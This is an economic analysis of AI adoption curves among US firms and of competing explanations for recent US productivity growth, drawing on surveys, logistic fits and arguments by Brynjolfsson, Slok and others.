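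Adoption among firms was still speeding up in the autumn of 2026. Even its percentage growth rate rose, from 14% to 20% per 20 weeks, whereas on a logistic curve that rate always falls. A logistic fit to these three averages therefore gives no ceiling. A forecaster has to assume one, and can then estimate the midpoint by applying the straight-line method to the earliest and latest averages.

| Assumed ceiling (% of firms) | Midpoint | Adoption implied for late April 2026 (%) |
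|---|---|---|
| 30 | September 2025 | 21.0 |
| 50 | November 2026 | 20.6 |
| 100 | December 2028 | 20.5 |

The observed figure for late April was 19.9%, below all three curves, so the acceleration was sharper than in any of them. The curve with the lowest ceiling fits worst, because it implies that adoption growth peaked more than a year ago, while the surveys show growth increasing. The curves with ceilings of 50% and 100% differ by only 0.1 percentage points in April 2026, although their midpoints are two years apart.

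The latest two results, 24.2% and 25.0%, can't show whether the acceleration has continued. From 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and explained in the question that the term had been renamed. The new wording alone may have changed some respondents' answers.

When AI adoption meets or exceeds firms' plans, that is a sign that a slowdown is not close. In the first months of 2026, 20 to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By autumn, about a quarter were using it. In 2023, by contrast, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

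The share of workers using generative AI on the job was still rising at the last survey. It rose by 9.7 percentage points in the year to November 2025, with the strongest growth in the final three months. Daily use grew by about the same percentage, but from a much lower base.

### How much work AI touches

Adding users raises productivity only to the extent that they use AI for real work. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that the average executive uses it for 1.5 hours a week. Generative AI was involved in 4.1% of all US work hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025, according to a tracker by Alex Bick of the St. Louis Fed and colleagues, which The Economist cited in February in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

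These shares allow a rough estimate of AI's contribution to growth. The Economist took studies in which AI raised productivity by 15 to 30% on the work it was used for. Only the increase in use adds to growth, so the calculation is

1.6 points × 15% ≈ 0.24 points

1.6 points × 30% ≈ 0.48 points

The Economist rounded this to 0.25–0.5 points over the past year and called it almost certainly too high. The estimate assumes that people use all the time they save productively, but some of that time goes on checking AI's output or on longer breaks. Even if the estimate were correct, a boost of that size would take 25 years to detect from quarterly growth rates.

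Executives report even less effect from AI. Nine in ten of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. They also expected it to cut jobs, while their employees expected it to create them.

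### Fitted midpoints that disagree

The two estimates of AI's midpoint that differ most come from the same paper. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* checked its adoption curve against several data series. It estimated a midpoint between mid-2023 and mid-2024 from a McKinsey survey, and one in 2030 from a logistic curve fitted to the share of job advertisements on Indeed that mention AI.

The earlier date is based on one number, the 62% of companies that were at least experimenting with AI agents in mid-2025. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that is one to two years past the midpoint if k is between about 0.25 and 0.5. But only 23% of companies in the same survey were expanding their use of agents. The same calculation with that figure puts the midpoint between about 2028 and 2030, close to the date from the job advertisements. The midpoint therefore depends mostly on whether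 companies that are only experimenting count as adopters.

The Indeed fit is itself poor, with an R² of only 0.39 on 373 weekly figures. The share of advertisements then rose from 2.7% in March 2025 to 4.8% in February 2026, much faster than the fitted steepness of 0.13 allows. The paper reasonably treats the series as a measure of demand for AI workers rather than adoption, but a forecaster with only this series would have no obvious reason to distrust the 2030 date.

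### Brynjolfsson and Slok

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the gains from AI had begun to appear. According to Ma, he estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and said the economy was moving along the J-curve from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

He inferred that productivity was rising because output was growing much faster than jobs. Official statisticians had just cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters' running estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth was 3.7%. Days later, the first official estimate was only 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. BLS then estimated productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024.

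That weakened his evidence, but his conclusion may still be right. Growth averaged about 2.6% a year over the first three quarters of 2026, close to his figure for 2025, although nearly all of the strength came in one quarter. He had said that confirming a new trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, found no sign of AI that month in employment, productivity or inflation. Ma (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the data*, reports that Slok also found none in the profit margins or earnings forecasts of large listed companies outside the seven technology giants. Slok expects AI to help workers in some sectors rather than replace workers in all of them. The American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* similarly concluded that nothing in six quarters of data suggested a major change from AI.

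Slok and Brynjolfsson disagree less than their headlines imply. Slok says the data do not show an effect, and the calculation above suggests that an effect of half a point or less would be hard to detect. Brynjolfsson says there is an effect and that it is now large enough to see. For that to be true in 2025, AI would have had to add considerably more than The Economist's generous estimate. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics pointed to a more specific sign, which is that output in information and communication technology was rising while employment there fell. But those firms build and sell AI as well as use it, so their output could be rising because of demand for their products.

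### Explanations that need no gains for AI's users

Productivity can rise without AI making anyone better at their job. Williams (2026), in *A Quick Caution in the Productivity Data*, attributes the growth of the past few years to more capital per worker and to firms working their staff and equipment harder. Growth from the second source can't last, because there is a limit to how hard firms can work them. Williams considers this pattern typical of the years after a recession, and dates the improvement in growth from 2018, well before generative AI was widely used.

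Investment in AI raises output before anyone uses it. Building and equipping a data centre adds to GDP, and the finished centre adds to capital per worker. The Economist reports an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The net effect is smaller if many of the chips came from abroad, because GDP excludes imports. Even so, AI construction can drive a productivity boom, which would end when construction stopped, wherever AI stood on its adoption curve.

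Changes in the make-up of the workforce also affect output per hour. The Economist points to tighter immigration policy and a sharp fall in temporary jobs. The immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low. If people who supply 1% of all hours leave, and they produced half as much per hour as the average worker, output falls by 0.5% and hours by 1%. Output per hour then rises by about 0.5%, although nobody has become more productive. BLS adjusts TFP for workers' age, education and sex, and those factors added 0.4 points to growth in 2025, compared with the usual 0.3. This adjustment would miss much of a shift between industries.

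Firms' own reports fit these explanations better than they fit Brynjolfsson's. Tabarrok notes that the Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Two years earlier, 94.6% reported no change. The other 5.4% reported a change when only about 5% of firms used AI, so at least a few of the answers must have been guesses. Still, if AI explained the weak hiring of 2025, more than 2% of firms should have reported a decrease.

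### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions, and several of the necessary series already exist.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes its users more productive | TFP speeds up after adjusting for how hard firms work, and the industries that use AI most improve most | TFP growth fell to 0.8% in 2025, and no industry comparison has settled the question |
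| Business cycle | Growth fades as hiring recovers or firms run out of spare capacity | Growth has not faded, but hiring is still weak |
| Investment in data centres | Capital per hour explains the gain, which ends when investment slows | Capital added 0.9 points in 2025, less than in 2024 |
| Changes in who is employed | Total productivity rises faster than productivity within industries | Workforce skills added only 0.1 points more than usual in 2025 |

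The most promising test is to compare industries, as David and Wright did for electricity. According to Allen's figures, about 33% of firms in professional services and 30% in finance used AI at the end of 2025, far more than the average. If growth in output per hour speeds up more in those industries than in industries that use AI less, the difference would be hard to explain by the business cycle. However, output is difficult to measure in professional services, where AI is most common, so the test is weakest there.

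Slok's finding on profits may already be out of date. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI doing work that people used to do could explain both changes, but the profit figure includes the technology giants that Slok left out, and profits also rise when wages lag behind prices.

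A recession would be the hardest test, because it would end the extra effort that Williams describes and probably much of the data-centre investment. If productivity growth continued through one, it would be much harder to explain without AI. The next quarterly figure, due on 4 February 2027, will add only one observation, and it usually takes dozens to show a change in trend.
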